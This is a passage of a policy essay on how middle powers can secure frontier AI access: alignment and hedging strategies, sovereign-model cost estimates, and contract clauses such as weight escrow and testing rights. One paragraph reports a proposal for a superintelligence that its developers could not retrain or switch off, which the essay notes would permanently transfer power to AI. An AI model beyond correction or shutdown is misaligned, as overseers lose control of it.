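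Washington may also punish buyers for keeping the option open. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined along with Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, so it could also cover a group of middle powers buying AI together. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

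A country that downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them domestically gets part of the benefit with less risk. It doesn't need the Chinese government's continued permission, and it can keep buying from American developers.

### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House's four strategies for middle powers combine these sources of leverage in different ways. A country that *specialises* concentrates its money on one or two parts of the supply chain where it already has an advantage. This is difficult because the country must predict which parts the industry will need in ten years.

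A country that *aligns* commits itself to the United States or China in return for privileged access. Chatham House advises such a country to ask for technology transfer when it aligns, which is sound advice because it can make that commitment only once. Chatham House also recommends a written agreement that guarantees access and sets the conditions for suspending it. Its model of a country aligning from a position of strength is the UAE, but even the UAE's G42 has a permit to import advanced chips that expires in April 2027.

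Countries can *share* by pooling their money and negotiating together, which makes it harder to isolate any one of them, but they need enough trust and discipline to stay united under pressure. Countries can also *hedge* by buying from several suppliers and building their own systems only where independence is essential. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services but also pays for Japanese-language models. Chatham House recommends setting money aside and negotiating with substitute suppliers in advance. Hedging takes skilled staff and can make every supplier's government suspicious.

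Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" as a way for countries to preserve a choice between the United States and China. They would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, keep national control over how they use it, and continue to import the rest.

Brookings sees the best opportunity in AI for machines and industry, where American platforms are less established. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing with China on price would fail. Brookings recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, whose operators may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

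A coalition could start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still obstruct it. Its robotics model is due around 2030. Brookings estimates that the coalition's wider effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national schemes could provide tens of billions. Even if the effort succeeded, the coalition would need to import general-purpose frontier models for some uses, though it would have factory data and customers that the developers of those models want.

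### Import, build or pool?

Leicht has argued both for importing frontier AI and for building it. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argued in early 2026 that middle powers could not catch up and should focus on making imports reliable. A national developer slightly behind the frontier might even do harm, because governments would be tempted to make businesses use its weaker models.

He separated three risks of importing AI. The first is higher prices, or a weaker model for the same price, and his remedy is competition. Data centres should be able to run models from several developers, and governments should own software for switching between models. The second is reduced supply, if a developer moves its limited computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, so he recommended using several inference providers in different places and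 building some domestic capacity despite its cost.

The third risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht thought no country could eliminate this risk at a reasonable cost, but secure domestic data centres could protect the most sensitive uses. Allies could also keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback. He called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility.

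Four months later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its newest models. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic reasons and barely considered its allies, so economic ties might not restrain it next time. He argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States stays this unpredictable, middle powers would be secure only with a frontier model of their own.

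He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and stresses that this is a rough guess.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
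| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy supply and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

The project would need Nvidia's chips, which Washington could withhold. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block on chips by restricting EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia, which needs these supplies, would then lobby for the project in Washington. This is a cleverer threat than the Netherlands could make alone. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to join, but doubts that South Korea or Japan would. Without those two, the shield would depend heavily on ASML, whose leverage has already proved weaker than hoped.

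Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a *fast-follower*, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, followers cannot study or copy them, and if it doesn't, importing those models is better. But he does not account for short interruptions. The US government's order kept Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks, and a model a few months behind could have kept many services running. Such a model would also improve a country's fallback in every negotiation, even if the country never had to switch to it.

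Others hope to avoid most of the cost. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers pool their research and bet on new methods that might need less money. Leicht thinks such bets are unlikely to succeed, since a developer with far more computing power would probably find a better method first. Governments have so far spent very little by his standards. Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit trying to design safer AI, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). Canada is also investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

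Leicht does not expect the project to happen and thinks access deals are the realistic course. In reply, guywj proposes that middle powers first pool their control of key supplies, such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use it to bargain for access to American models. This needs the same political agreement as Leicht's project but not the $500 billion. If the bargaining failed, the coalition could then build a model.

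That order makes sense, but the first step is somewhat riskier than guywj suggests. A failed threat would encourage the United States to develop its own suppliers, as South Korea did, and the coalition would then have less leverage to protect a later project. The coalition would do better to begin with joint purchasing and offers of supply, which do less damage if they fail.

### Writing the contract

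Leicht recommends a framework agreement between a government and a developer that also sets conditions for private customers. Ordinary subscriptions are too unstable because young companies keep changing their prices and products. The table lists the clauses most useful to a partner and what the developer's home government could do despite them.

| Clause | Problem it addresses | What the home government could still do |
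|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed before building | The developer demands more after the partner has spent its money | Refuse or revoke a licence, and ask for concessions of its own |
| Reserved capacity | The developer gives computing power to other customers | Order the developer to serve the government first |
| Freedom to change models | Rising prices and dependence on one supplier | Restrict all American models at once |
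| Notice before withdrawal | Sudden loss of service | Order an immediate suspension |
| Weights in escrow | Permanent loss of the model | Forbid their release |
| Training for local engineers | The partner gains no lasting know-how | Stop further training, but not erase what engineers have learned |
| Testing rights for each new model | Access that the developer can refuse at the next release | Delay or block early access |

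A weaker partner can improve its terms by settling them before it builds. In the worked example of hold-up, a weak partner gained 15 by settling the price first. Nobody can set a price for a model that does not exist yet, but the contract can include a pricing rule, such as never charging the partner more than American businesses pay. The partner can also build in stages, starting each one only after the developer has kept its promises for the previous one.

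*Reserved capacity.* A promise of "reasonable efforts" gives the partner little protection in a shortage, so the contract should specify how much computing power the partner gets at the busiest hours and which customers the developer will cut first. Leicht warns that suppliers can always cite constraints outside the contract, as oil exporters do, so the partner also needs the right to see how the developer allocates its capacity. Chips that the partner owns and keeps in its own country give better protection.

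To be able to change models, a weaker partner should own its instructions, test questions and training data, and be free to run other developers' models on its chips. A developer will probably charge more for this, since a customer that can easily leave is worth less to it. These terms give little protection against the US government unless at least one alternative model is open-weight or comes from outside the United States.

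A partner could negotiate for six months' notice before a developer withdraws a model. This would help when the developer retires a model for commercial reasons, but not against a government order like the one in June, which took effect at once and which no contract could have delayed. Suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them when a government forbids performance, but the partner can still negotiate who bears the loss. The contract could require the developer to provide an older model, stop collecting minimum payments, release the partner from any exclusivity and apply for a licence on its behalf. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so an automatic switch to one of them would have worked.

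A weaker partner could ask for the model's weights to be held in escrow. A neutral custodian would keep a copy and release it to the partner if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew without good reason. Buyers of business software already do this with source code. To use the weights, the partner would also need the software that runs the model, suitable chips and people who can maintain it. The custodian would become a target for thieves.

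The escrowed copy must also be recent, because AISI's results suggest that a model more than about seven months old may be no better at cyber tasks than one that anyone can download for free. Escrow is therefore most useful for a version that the developer has adapted to the partner's data. Releasing the copy abroad would probably count as an export, so the partner needs a licence in advance, which the US government could later revoke.

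*Training for local engineers.* Developers that refuse to teach anyone to train a competing model may still agree to teach customers to adapt, evaluate and operate existing ones. The contract should specify how many engineers will work on real systems and for how long. South Korea learned reactor design this way. This clause is the most durable because what engineers learn cannot be taken back, though American export rules could limit what foreign engineers see. A weaker partner can also gain expertise by hiring a developer's former staff, but Leicht expects this to become less useful as companies restrict what each employee knows.

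A clause on testing rights should cover every new model and specify which versions the testers get, how many days they have and what they may publish. The clause is most vulnerable if it promises tests before the worldwide release, because the June executive order lets the American government see models first, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* emphasises. A partner can protect itself better by requiring tests before its own ministries use the model, a rule it can enforce without anyone's permission. If the developer or Washington delays access, the ministries wait and lose some time with the new model.

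A contract with a developer cannot bind Washington, so the partner needs a separate agreement that sets out when the US government may suspend supply, as Chatham House recommends. The government could still break that agreement, but it would at least have to give a reason, and other buyers would notice.

### Access in exchange for safety commitments

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that countries should be able to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. A country that trains no frontier models would give up little by agreeing, much as the UAE gave up little when it promised not to enrich uranium. But certification would not give the country a right to test the models it imports.

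Belfield's other proposal, a public–private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, would give partners more than his first. The members would train frontier models together and share the costs, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which each ally belongs to one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft.

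The partnership would assess risks before each training run and test the model during and after it. Allies could then use the model over the internet, or approved organisations in each country could receive the weights and adapt them to local needs. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities. Allies would get both a role in safety testing and a working copy they could modify, which none of the published country deals offers.

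The United States would still make the main decisions. Belfield expects it to consult its allies without giving them a vote, and to keep the computing clusters on American soil. Allies could leave, but they could not recover what they had already spent, so they would face hold-up by a government instead of a company. He argues that allies have some leverage because the United States needs their chip equipment, talent and energy, and because they could threaten to build a model without American involvement. He considers the partnership less feasible than a private or purely national project. Washington's recent practice of reviewing models first and sharing them later makes it look even less likely.

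Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain over how the most powerful AI behaves, insisting that any future superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system or switch it off, which would permanently transfer power to AI. It more modestly proposes that the US government disclose the rules its most powerful models follow. This would help allies and leave humans in control.

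Middle powers have started to make joint demands on safety. In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE, but not Britain. In November, several governments and developers signed a declaration promising to work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Global News quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who doubts the declaration will work without regulators to follow it up.

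Both documents ask for safety without offering or withholding anything. An unnamed adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* thought that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked leverage. The September group has more to bargain with, including energy in Norway, data-centre sites in the UAE and public contracts in all its members. Its governments could agree to buy frontier models only from developers that let one of the group's safety institutes test each new version first.
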